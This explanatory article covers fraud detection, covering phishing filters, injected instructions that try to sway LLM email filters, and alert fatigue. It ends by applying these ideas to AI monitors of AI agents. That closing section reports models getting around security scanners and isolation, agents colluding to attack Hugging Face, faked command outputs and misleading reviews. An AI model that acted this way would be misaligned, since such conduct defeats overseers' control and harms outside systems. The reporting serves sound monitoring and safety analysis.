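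Hasan and colleagues added each of six types of instruction to their 189 reworded emails, which made 1,134 test cases. GPT-4o missed 1.1% of them, Grok-3 1.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 2.9%. Two of the three models did better than on the same emails without instructions, where GPT-4o missed 4.2% and Claude 12.7%. The instructions apparently made the emails look more suspicious, which is reasonable, since honest senders rarely tell a filter what to decide.

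One type of instruction seemed more effective in a separate test, where Grok-3 missed 12.3% of 1,000 original phishing emails. But Grok-3 was only 88% accurate on the unaltered dataset those emails came from, so it might have missed many of them anyway. The experiment used simple, visible instructions, and an attacker who refined them against a particular filter could do better.

Attackers can also exploit the operator's own instructions if they can guess them, as with the domain-matching prompt that Litvak tested.

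### Many versions of one fraud

Filters and security teams have long benefited from attackers sending the same message to many people. If 30 employees receive the same fraudulent email and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 96% chance that at least one will, and the company can then delete every copy. If all 30 emails are different, a report may expose only one of them.

At its 2026 conference, Proofpoint described an attacker who wrote to more than 30 real estate agents at the same company, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). Each message came from a different real mailbox and asked about a different property in different words. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting.

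Proofpoint argues that generative AI is removing the behavioral clues that filters rely on, such as awkward language, reused templates and odd timing. It recommends analyzing what the sender wants the reader to do. The company sells a product that works this way, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Independent studies, including the rewording experiments, support the part of the claim about wording. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) also found that phishing written by LLMs shares more vocabulary with legitimate email than older phishing does.

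The evidence gives less support to the broader claim that behavior is becoming less useful for detecting fraud. When Toth and colleagues gave Gemini-3.1-Pro the sender, links and attachment names as well as the text, the number of phishing emails it labeled legitimate fell from 33 to 13, and the number of legitimate emails it labeled phishing fell from 398 to 215. This test probably overstates the benefit, because an LLM had invented most of the sender and link details and had to give phishing variants fake or lookalike domains, which an attacker using a hijacked account would not need.

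Proofpoint's example also contains behavioral clues. In one conversation, an inquiry arrived at 2:58 a.m., followed 13 minutes later by a meeting invitation whose link redirected through google.com to an unrelated website. More than 30 agents at one company received the same request from people who had never written to them. A filter that compared messages across the company might have connected them, even though each looked normal alone.

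Attackers can disguise intent too. *SoK* compared LLM-written phishing emails that two detectors both caught with those that only one caught. In the second group, urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common, and requests involving a login or account were 17 to 34 points less common. A request to join a video meeting is ordinary in business email, so by itself it is weak evidence of fraud.

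### A cloned voice that starts late

According to Pappas (2026) in *Deepfake fraud prevention has a fatal flaw. And fraudsters already know it*, most organizations that screen calls for synthetic voices check only the opening moments. Fraudsters therefore begin with a real voice and switch to a clone after the check.

Pappas writes for Modulate, which sells software that monitors whole calls, and gives no count of such cases. But the tactic is plausible. If a detector catches 95% of the cloned voices it analyzes, but 40% of the fraudsters who use them wait until it has stopped analyzing the call, recall drops to 57%.

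Monitoring the whole call closes this gap but gives the detector many more chances to flag a genuine customer. A bank could instead run a second check when the caller asks to move money or change a password. If each check had a false-positive rate of 0.2%, two would flag at most 0.4% of genuine callers. The fraudster would then have to use the clone during a check or make the request in another voice.

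### Decoys that use up reviewers' time

Attackers can also target the people who read the alarms. Suppose a team can review 200 alarms a day and normally receives 40. An attacker sends 2,000 harmless but suspicious-looking messages along with one real fraud, and all of them trigger alarms. If the team picks 200 of the 2,041 alarms at random, it has about a 10% chance of reading the alarm for the attacker's fraud. The operator may respond by raising the threshold, which could let the fraud through without any alarm.

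Dalvi and colleagues mentioned attackers deliberately causing false positives as a problem for future research in 2004, and LLMs have since made it easy to write decoys that don't resemble one another. A flood of decoys is at least easy to notice. Reviewers can group alarms that share a sender, link or request, and read the alarms with the largest possible losses first. Attackers can also do the opposite and make attacks so rare that reviewers stop expecting them.

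### Signals that are costly to fake

Defenders can respond by relying on signals that cost more to change than wording. In the game described by Dalvi and colleagues, the sender gives up when a disguise costs more than it would gain. Suppose a fraudster makes $50,000 from one target in 10,000, or an average of $5 per target. Tailoring an email with an LLM cost Czybik and colleagues less than $0.03, so better wording is almost always worth paying for.

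A convincing sending history is harder to buy, but its cost per target depends on how many targets can share it. If a fraudster spent $1,000 and a year building a domain's reputation, then used the domain against all 10,000 targets, the reputation would cost $0.10 per target. A history of real correspondence has to be built separately for each target, and if that cost $20 per person, this fraud would lose money. LLMs can reduce that cost by writing the messages, but they can't make a month-old relationship look a year old.

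Signals that are expensive to fake give less protection to people who handle large payments. If a fraudster expected one accounts clerk in 100 to send $50,000, each clerk targeted would be worth $500 on average, and spending $20 on correspondence with each would be worthwhile. Stealing the password to a supplier's mailbox might be even cheaper, because the mailbox already has a genuine history with every customer.

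A clerk can guard against this kind of theft by calling the number already in her company's records to confirm a change of bank details. A fraudster who controls only the supplier's mailbox won't receive the call, so a cloned voice won't help. He would also have to take over the phone line or have already changed the number in the records. The check works only if the clerk ignores any new number in the email.

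### Retraining and its limits

Operators can also retrain a filter on the messages it missed. Afane and colleagues trained three simple detectors on emails that LLMs had reworded, and the detectors' recall on other reworded emails rose by 10 to 13 percentage points. The test contained only phishing emails, so it doesn't show whether the retrained detectors also flagged more legitimate mail.

The gains may not last when attackers change tools. In *SoK*, changing only the LLM that wrote the phishing changed every detector's detection rate. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek's model, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. Their Matthews correlation coefficients were nearly identical, at about 0.20, so XGBoost must have raised many more false alarms.

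Some filters stay accurate longer than these results suggest. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, trained detectors on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and tested them on phishing from 2015 to 2024. The reported accuracy of 94.26% and F1 score of 84.39% imply that the detectors caught about 93% of the newer phishing, so much of it must have resembled the old. The same scores imply a false-positive rate of about 5.5%, or 55,000 false alarms per million legitimate emails. All the legitimate emails came from one company between 1997 and 2002, so the test doesn't show how the detectors would handle modern business mail.

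Retraining also requires labeled examples, which are expensive to collect. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that detects when its performance may be declining and retrains itself without human labels. It needed fewer retrainings in a test on blog data, but spam is common enough to supply plenty of examples, and fraud may not be.

Rare fraud supplies very few new examples for retraining a filter. If BEC makes up one email in 50,000 and a new trick appears in a tenth of those emails, a company will receive, on average, two examples in a million emails. If the filter is retrained only on emails it flagged, its training data will omit the ones it missed, so the company depends on employees to report them. The alternating results in the repeated game are also a reason to keep old examples in the training data, because attackers can return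 to a trick once the filter no longer penalizes it.

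## What do false alarms cost, and how should the response be chosen?

A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time or delays an honest person, and a long run of them makes people less likely to act on the next alarm. Whether an alarm justifies a warning, a phone call or a blocked payment depends on the chance of fraud and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The analyst behind "99% false positives"

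Most research on people who review alarms for a living comes from security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Their alarms mostly concern break-ins rather than fraudulent messages, but real attacks are just as rare.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven centers. Fourteen of the survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised alarms when nothing had happened, and two disagreed. Estimates of precision varied widely. One respondent said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

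The 99% in the title comes from one analyst, who said in an interview that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." In the terms used here, that is a precision of 1%, not a false-positive rate of 99%.

The interviewees also said that most of these alarms were accurate in a narrow sense. For example, a tool might correctly report an outdated version of Java on a computer where the company has decided to keep it. Analysts call an alarm a benign trigger when the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity was legitimate. This may explain why analysts in an earlier study did not consider false positives a major problem, although researchers had assumed they were.

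If an email fraud screen flags requests to change bank details, it will raise a false alarm when a real supplier changes banks. The screen correctly identifies the request, so better analysis of the text would not prevent the false alarm. Someone has to find out whether the supplier really changed banks.

Analysts often cannot switch off a rule that raises false alarms. One interviewee had a customer that apparently sold fold-down tables. Every sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data. The team had to keep the rule in case of a real attack.

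Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and recorded opinions instead of measuring errors. They give one example of the harm distrust can do. Before the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target, a new detection tool found the malware and raised an alarm. One security team passed the alarm to another, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that feature. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, disabling it is common, because teams that receive many false alarms don't trust a tool to act alone.

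### 115 million alerts

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They also worked out why the alerts from the last 20 months of that period had occurred.

| Cause of alert | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
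| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Precision depends on what counts as a true alarm. About one alert in 13,000 was true if only successful attacks count, but at least 27% were if failed attacks count too. Even the lower figure makes the system look better than it was, because a single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, nearly as many as the total for all successful attacks in the period.

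Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing else, they would each have 19 seconds per alert. In the November break-in, the attacker got in at 3:42 a.m. and the first alert followed two minutes later, but no analyst recognized the attack until 7:11 a.m.

More alerts would not have solved the problem, since four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 did not appear in the network alerts. The center runs an unusually open network for outside researchers, so a company's numbers could be quite different.

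### Correct verdicts without correct reasons

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested how well analysts judge alarms when they have time to look at them. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations center six real cases from that center. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes, or about five minutes per case. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true and wrote down why.

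The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%, but they gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. In one case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed an alarm about a software developer's network traffic, but only one could say what had caused it. Some analysts said they lacked information, although nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the center's database.

The 83% score is less impressive than it sounds because four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed every case would have scored 67%. On the two real attacks, the analysts were right in 19 of 24 decisions. Real attacks were also far more common in the exercise than at work, and the analysts knew it was a test.

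Analysts' explanations matter because teams use their verdicts to decide which alarms to silence. An analyst who dismisses an alarm because it feels normal cannot say which similar alarms are safe to ignore. If the team then silences the wrong alarms, the mistake can last. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that suppressions of false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

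### Rare attacks are easier to miss

Filters remove most fraud before it reaches ordinary recipients, so a recipient may see none for months. People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, used a simulated office job to test whether people miss more attacks when attacks are rare. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, so each halving of the attack rate reduced it by roughly the same amount.

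The experiment had only 33 students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). Each student in the 1% group saw just three attacks, so if the groups were equal, the result for that rate rests on about 33 attacks in total. In a real inbox where one email in 50,000 is fraudulent, the rate is 500 times lower than the lowest rate tested, so the curve cannot show how many attacks people would miss there.

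Later studies of email had conflicting results. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) reports three experiments. In the second, 54 people sorted 100 emails, of which 5, 25 or 50 were phishing, according to the summary in *Within-Email Visual Emphasis and Phishing Detection Accuracy*. Participants were worse at telling phishing from legitimate mail when phishing was rare. But detection was close to chance in all three experiments, so the task may have been too hard to show how large the effect is. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023), a master's thesis that used real emails, compared phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20% and found no significant difference in missed phishing.

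The evidence for the low-prevalence effect is stronger outside email. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people in laboratory searches can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

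This is partly because people raise their own threshold. When threats in X-rayed baggage become rare, observers miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes. That is a reasonable adjustment to a low base rate, but it is dangerous if one missed threat does much more harm than a false alarm. In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake-ID checks, people made more errors on whichever was rarer, matching or mismatched faces. Bank employees who almost never speak to an impostor may therefore accept one too easily.

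Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automation makes attacks rarer and people then miss a larger share of those that remain. This is still no reason to filter less. Suppose 200 attacks reach a company's employees, who fall for 20% of them, so 40 succeed. If a filter stops 190 and the employees fall for 40% of the other ten, four succeed.

Companies can make attacks seem more common by sending employees simulated phishing, which Kaspersky recommends and sells. One series of search experiments gives this idea some support. It tested seven remedies for the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets when they are rare. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and they also increased false alarms.

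### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response among people who receive many alarms, most of them false. Someone who sees a warning on every email from outside the company may ignore it even if fraud is common. The prevalence effect, in contrast, comes from targets being rare, so a person who has never seen a warning can still miss a fraud.

A better filter should reduce alert fatigue among analysts if it raises fewer false alarms, but if it stops more fraud, it makes fraud rarer in everyone else's inbox and could strengthen the prevalence effect there.

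Analysts who review alarms face both problems, because the base rate of fraud in their queue is the detector's precision. At a precision of 0.2%, they dismiss about 500 false alarms for each real fraud.

Researchers mention alert fatigue more often than they measure it. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that false alarms often make up more than 95% of an intrusion detector's alarms, but that few quantitative experiments had tested how analysts perform. It presents a platform for running such experiments. Sawyer found in *Cyber Vigilance* that people did worse on a cyber-defense task as real signals became rarer and as events arrived faster. Colcombe found in a dissertation that automated aids with more false alarms made people worse at other tasks they were doing at the same time. An accounts clerk who keeps stopping to read warnings may likewise make more mistakes in her ordinary work.

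### Costs to senders, callers and customers

False alarms also harm honest people, who often don't know the cause. A supplier whose invoice goes to a junk folder may find out only when the payment is late.

Recipients also make errors. In an experiment reported in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people labeled 25.3% of phishing emails as legitimate and 11.2% of legitimate emails as phishing. At these rates, people judging a million emails, 20 of them fraudulent, would catch about 15 frauds and distrust about 112,000 legitimate emails. People at work are probably less suspicious than participants whose task is to look for phishing, so they should distrust fewer legitimate emails and miss more frauds.

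A false alarm on a phone call mostly wastes time and embarrasses the caller. In the earlier bank example, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1.5% flagged about 25,500 genuine callers in a year. If each had to spend three more minutes proving who they were, customers would lose about 1,275 hours in total, and employees would lose the same amount. The burden could also fall unevenly, because a detector can be much less accurate in some languages than in others.

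A blocked payment can do more harm. A customer can usually wait a day to send money to a friend, but a home buyer whose deposit arrives late may lose the house.

Banks are under pressure to step in more often. According to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026), over one in ten people in Ireland said they had been defrauded in 2025, compared with 3.9% in 2019. These figures measure the fraud that banks and customers failed to stop. A regulator deciding how much more banks should do would also need to know how many honest payments banks already delay.

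### When is it worth acting?

Let p be the probability that a flagged request is fraudulent, C the cost of acting on a legitimate one, and L the loss from a missed fraud. If the company acts, it pays C only when the request is legitimate, for an average cost of (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, its average loss is p × L. Acting is cheaper when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the cost rule:

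p > C ÷ (C + L)

Ulvila and Gaffney made the same comparison using odds. The comparison assumes that acting on a real fraud prevents the whole loss and costs nothing.

Suppose the clerk is about to pay a $50,000 invoice into a new bank account. In this invented example, the banner takes a few seconds to read, the callback takes 15 minutes, and blocking a genuine payment leads to late fees and a delayed delivery.

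| Response | Cost if the request is legitimate (C) | Act if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Warning banner | $0.10 | 1 in 500,001 |
| Callback to the supplier | $20 | 1 in 2,501 (0.04%) |
| Blocked payment | $5,000 | 1 in 11 (9.1%) |

The threshold for a callback depends strongly on the payment amount. For a $500 invoice it would be 3.8%, nearly 100 times as high. A single threshold for all payments will therefore lead to too many callbacks on small payments or too few on large ones.

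The banner's threshold is below the base rate of one in 50,000, so the rule appears to justify a banner on every such request. However, banners don't stop all fraud. In a phishing test described in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), 48.9% of the 94 people who opened an email without a security warning clicked its link, compared with 37.2% of the 86 who opened it with one. That is a reduction of about a quarter, though with so few people it could be due to chance. If a banner prevents only a quarter of the loss, L falls to $12,500 and the threshold rises to one in 125,001, which is still below the base rate.

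The larger omission is alert fatigue. A banner on every email doesn't help the reader pick out the fraudulent ones, and each needless banner makes the next one easier to ignore. If that effect cost $12.50 per banner, the threshold would be about one in 1,000. Nobody has measured the true cost, but $0.10, which covers only a few seconds of reading, is clearly too low.

### Graded responses

Suppose a request to change bank details has a 3% chance of being fraudulent. This is well above the threshold for a callback and well below the threshold for a block. The table shows the cost of giving the same response to 1,000 such requests, 30 of them fraudulent. It assumes callbacks miss 5% of frauds.

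| Response to all 1,000 requests | Cost to legitimate requests | Fraud losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Callback | $19,400 | $75,000 | $94,400 |
| Block | $4,850,000 | $0 | $4,850,000 |

Blocking every request would cost more than three times as much as ignoring the risk, while calling every supplier would cut the cost by about 94%. If a company could only block or do nothing, its cheaper option would be to do nothing and accept the $1.5 million in losses.

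The option of a callback also raises the threshold for blocking. The 9.1% threshold applies when the only alternative is to do nothing. If the alternative is a callback that catches 95% of frauds, an immediate block is cheaper only when the chance of fraud exceeds about 67%. For example, an email that fails BEC-Guard's sender check has an 11.7% chance of being fraudulent, which is high enough to justify a block over doing nothing, but a callback is a much better response.

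A callback works well because it adds evidence. Suppose the real supplier denies having changed banks in 95% of frauds, and mistakenly denies it in one genuine case in 1,000. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 950, which raises the chance of fraud from 3% to 97%. A confirmation lowers it to about 0.15%. Either answer makes the clerk's decision much easier, provided she calls the number already in her records.

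People seldom make such checks on their own. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants chose to seek more information for only 8% of phishing emails and 7% of genuine ones. A company can remove the choice by requiring a callback for every change of bank details on a large payment. With the costs above, this rule pays for itself if more than one change in 2,501 is fraudulent, and it doesn't depend on a detector flagging the request.

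Graded actions are more promising than graded labels. Colcombe also tested "likelihood alerts", which indicate how probable a problem is, and found that they did not offset the harm that extra false alarms did to people's other tasks. A banner interrupts the reader whether it is yellow or red, while a payment system that requires a second approval above a certain risk interrupts only the people who have to deal with that approval.

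These thresholds apply to actual probabilities, so a company can use them on a detector's scores only if the scores are calibrated for a realistic base rate.

### When reviewers run out of time

The cost rule treats each alarm separately, as if somebody were always free to check it. In the example with a million emails, the screen raised about 10,020 alarms with a precision of 0.2%. If every alarm concerned a $50,000 invoice, a callback would be worthwhile for all of them. At 15 minutes each, the calls would take about 2,500 hours, more than one employee works in a year.

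A team that cannot call about every alarm should rank alarms by the loss it expects to prevent per minute. A 3% chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $1,500, or $100 for each minute of a 15-minute call. A 50% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $500, or about $33 a minute. Sorting by probability of fraud would put the $1,000 alarm first.

Each check also costs more when reviewers' time is scarce. If a reviewer could prevent $100 of losses per minute on other alarms, a 15-minute callback costs about $1,500, and the threshold for making one on a $50,000 invoice rises from 0.04% to 2.9%, so the 3% request would only just qualify. Berkeley's budget of ten alerts a day was a simpler way to stay within reviewers' limited time, which attackers who send floods of decoys are trying to exhaust.

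### Delaying a payment

A bank can also hold a suspicious payment while it investigates, which usually harms an honest customer less than refusing it would. UK law normally requires a bank to complete a domestic transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has deceived the customer may take until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. It must tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

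"Reasonable grounds" is a legal standard, not a probability, but the cost rule gives a rough idea of how likely fraud must be to justify a delay. If a delay costs an honest customer £40 on average and a missed fraud costs £2,000, delaying is worthwhile above a 2% chance of fraud. At that threshold, a bank would delay 49 honest payments for each fraudulent one.

Who pays for each mistake affects how banks behave. A bank that bears none of the fraud losses has little financial reason to delay payments, while one that bears all of them and none of the customer's inconvenience will delay too many. The UK made banks bear more of both in the same month. One change required them to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves, up to £85,000 per claim.

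That trick also makes a phone call from the bank to its customer less effective than the clerk's call to her supplier. The supplier knows whether it changed banks, but a deceived customer believes the scammer's story and will often confirm the payment, perhaps with answers the scammer supplied. If half of the victims insisted on paying after the delay, the threshold in the example would rise from 2% to about 4%. The bank would do better to use the extra days to check the receiving account, because the person who controls it is the one hiding something.

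## Which of these lessons apply when AI monitors other AI systems?

The same base-rate arithmetic applies when AI monitors other AI systems, because serious misuse and misconduct are rare among the huge number of things AI systems do. A company that runs both the monitor and the monitored model has advantages over a bank or an email provider, since it can read complete histories, rerun suspicious cases and change the model. But the two models may make the same mistakes, and a single cause can lead hundreds of AI systems to misbehave at once.

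### What a monitor reads

Some monitors check for misuse, in which a person tries to get harmful help from a model. Others check for misconduct by the model itself, such as cheating on a test or getting around a security control. Misconduct is mainly a concern with agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by running commands, writing code and using websites. A transcript is the record of one conversation or one agent's run.

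The simplest monitors read only the text and actions in a transcript. Many also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors limited to actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Because the model has already computed these numbers, a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's probes, contrasts them with having another language model process the full output. It also cites research in which probes caught problems earlier than classifiers that read text.

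### Ten million transcripts a day

Suppose a monitor screens ten million transcripts a day and one in a million contains serious misconduct. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most ten true ones, so at best one alarm in 1,001 is correct. If a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers.

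For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million. A large AI company can measure a rate that low. The rule of three requires three million harmless transcripts, which this monitor would screen in about seven hours, and staff would have to check only the alarms. Independent testers of email filters had only a few hundred or a few thousand legitimate messages. But recall is as hard to measure here as it is for email.

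### Published error rates

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first version of the company's classifiers for blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help it would normally refuse. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary customers' requests did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

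An increase too small to be statistically significant can still affect many people. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports a false-positive rate of 0.38% for the first version. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse 38,000 exchanges out of ten million.

The next version did better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or 5,000 exchanges in ten million, after testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system. This rate includes correct refusals. If one exchange in a million were a real attempt at misuse, at most one refusal in 500 would be correct. If one in 10,000 were, at most a fifth of refusals would be correct.

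Low precision is easier to accept here than in a security team because nobody has to review a refusal. However, a false alarm leaves the user without an answer, and they may have to rephrase the question.

The system screens every exchange with a probe, which passes about 5.5% of them, or 550,000 in ten million, to a more powerful classifier. The final decision gives the probe's score a weight of 55% and the classifier's 45%, according to United Nations University. More than 99% of the exchanges that the probe passes on still get an answer.

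*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that computation fell by a factor of 40 compared with a baseline classifier that examines full exchanges. Running a computationally intensive classifier on only 5.5% of traffic would cut its computation by a factor of 18, so the rest of the reduction probably comes from using a classifier that needs less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

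Published error rates also depend on who labels the test cases. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) used labels from an LLM judge to train probes to recognize people using a model for hacking. A probe that repeats the judge's mistakes would look accurate when tested against the judge's labels. The evaluation also left out passages without a label, which may include some of the hardest cases.

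*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks because the model kept finding ways around its restrictions. OpenAI added a monitor and other safeguards, then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

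This test measures recall only on known cases and doesn't measure false alarms. OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version conservative and has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt users less often.

### What an AI company can do that a bank cannot

An AI company can follow an agent's whole history. In one of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked a model from using an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone, but the sequence was plainly an attempt to get around the scanner, and this aim was explicit in the model's reasoning. An email filter rarely has such direct evidence of what a sender intends.

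The company can also rerun a suspicious task to see whether the model behaves the same way, which a bank cannot do with a phone call. OpenAI cautions that a replay may not reproduce the original behavior, because models act partly at random and the reconstructed setting is imperfect. One clean replay therefore proves little. Even after 60 clean replays, misconduct could still occur in up to 5% of runs, by the rule of three.

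OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. The user's response adds evidence, like the accounts clerk's call to her supplier, because the person who assigned the task usually knows whether she authorized the action. In the example with ten million transcripts, if each false pause cost $5 of a user's time, 10,000 would cost $50,000 a day. If the monitor caught all ten bad transcripts, that would be $5,000 for each, which would be cheap if each one could lead to a serious security breach.

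The pauses would also be spread over many users, so each person would see few of them. This should limit alert fatigue, but a user eager to finish a task may approve something she should have stopped.

### When 700 agents misbehave together

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden piece of data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. METR, which evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

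OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a server that supplied software packages. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

These 700 decisions were not independent, because many of the agents had the same problem, a task that was impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

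The agents also influenced one another. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused over whether to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

An average base rate is misleading when misconduct comes in clusters like this, as it is with bursts of phishing. At ten million transcripts a day, a rate of one in a million works out to 700 bad transcripts in 70 days. The table shows what happens if all 700 occur in a single two-day attack and the monitor's false-positive rate is 0.1%.

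| | Bad transcripts a day | False alarms a day | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 70 days | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| The 68 quiet days | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| The two days of the attack | 350 | 10,000 | 3.4% |

Reviewers would see nothing but false alarms for weeks, which is when people are most likely to stop looking carefully.

Clusters can also make an attack easier to notice. If false alarms were independent, their daily total would usually stay between about 9,800 and 10,200, so 350 extra alarms would stand out, especially if reviewers grouped alarms by the server or website involved. But false alarms can cluster too, for example when a broken tool makes thousands of agents behave oddly on the same day.

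With so many bad transcripts, even a poor monitor might catch one. If it had a 1% chance of flagging each of the 700, and its errors were independent, it would still have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one. But the agents shared messages and excuses, so a monitor that missed one transcript because of an excuse would probably miss many. A single correct flag could also go unnoticed among the 20,000 false alarms of those two days.

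OpenAI had warnings before the attack but did not stop the tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed models reaching the internet in late May and a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several missed signs. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

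OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to improve the monitor's recall. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym asks agents to hack software, so those safeguards might also have flagged agents that followed the rules.

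An AI company can lower the base rate of misbehavior among its agents, which an email provider can't do with fraudsters. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when the agents ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products.

Such a drop would prevent a lot of harm but make the monitor's alarms less precise. If the base rate in the example fell from one in a million to one in 100 million, there would be one bad transcript every ten days, among 100,000 false alarms.

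### Shared blind spots

METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. It accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026).

One of METR's footnotes shows how this can go wrong. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look innocent. A commenter quotes the footnote under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the announcement of the report on the forum LessWrong.

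The AI reviewer that summarized this transcript did not make clear that the behavior was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer said the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no specific evidence that either reviewer had deliberately played down the deception. This single case doesn't show how often AI reviewers make such mistakes.

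As with email screens, a second reviewer helps little if both overlook the same cases. A model from another company might make different mistakes, although models trained on similar text could still share some.

Another kind of evidence may help more, much as BEC-Guard's check of the sender complemented its check of the wording. The alert that finally led OpenAI to uncover the July activity came from security monitoring, which detected an unusual use of credentials. Security records also help when a transcript is unreliable. METR found that agents had faked the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

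### Training against the monitor

Fraudsters adapt to a filter by noticing which messages get through. Training can adapt a model to its monitor in a similar way, without the model intending it. If developers penalize the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm, training reinforces whatever avoids the alarm, which could be good behavior or misconduct that the monitor cannot detect.

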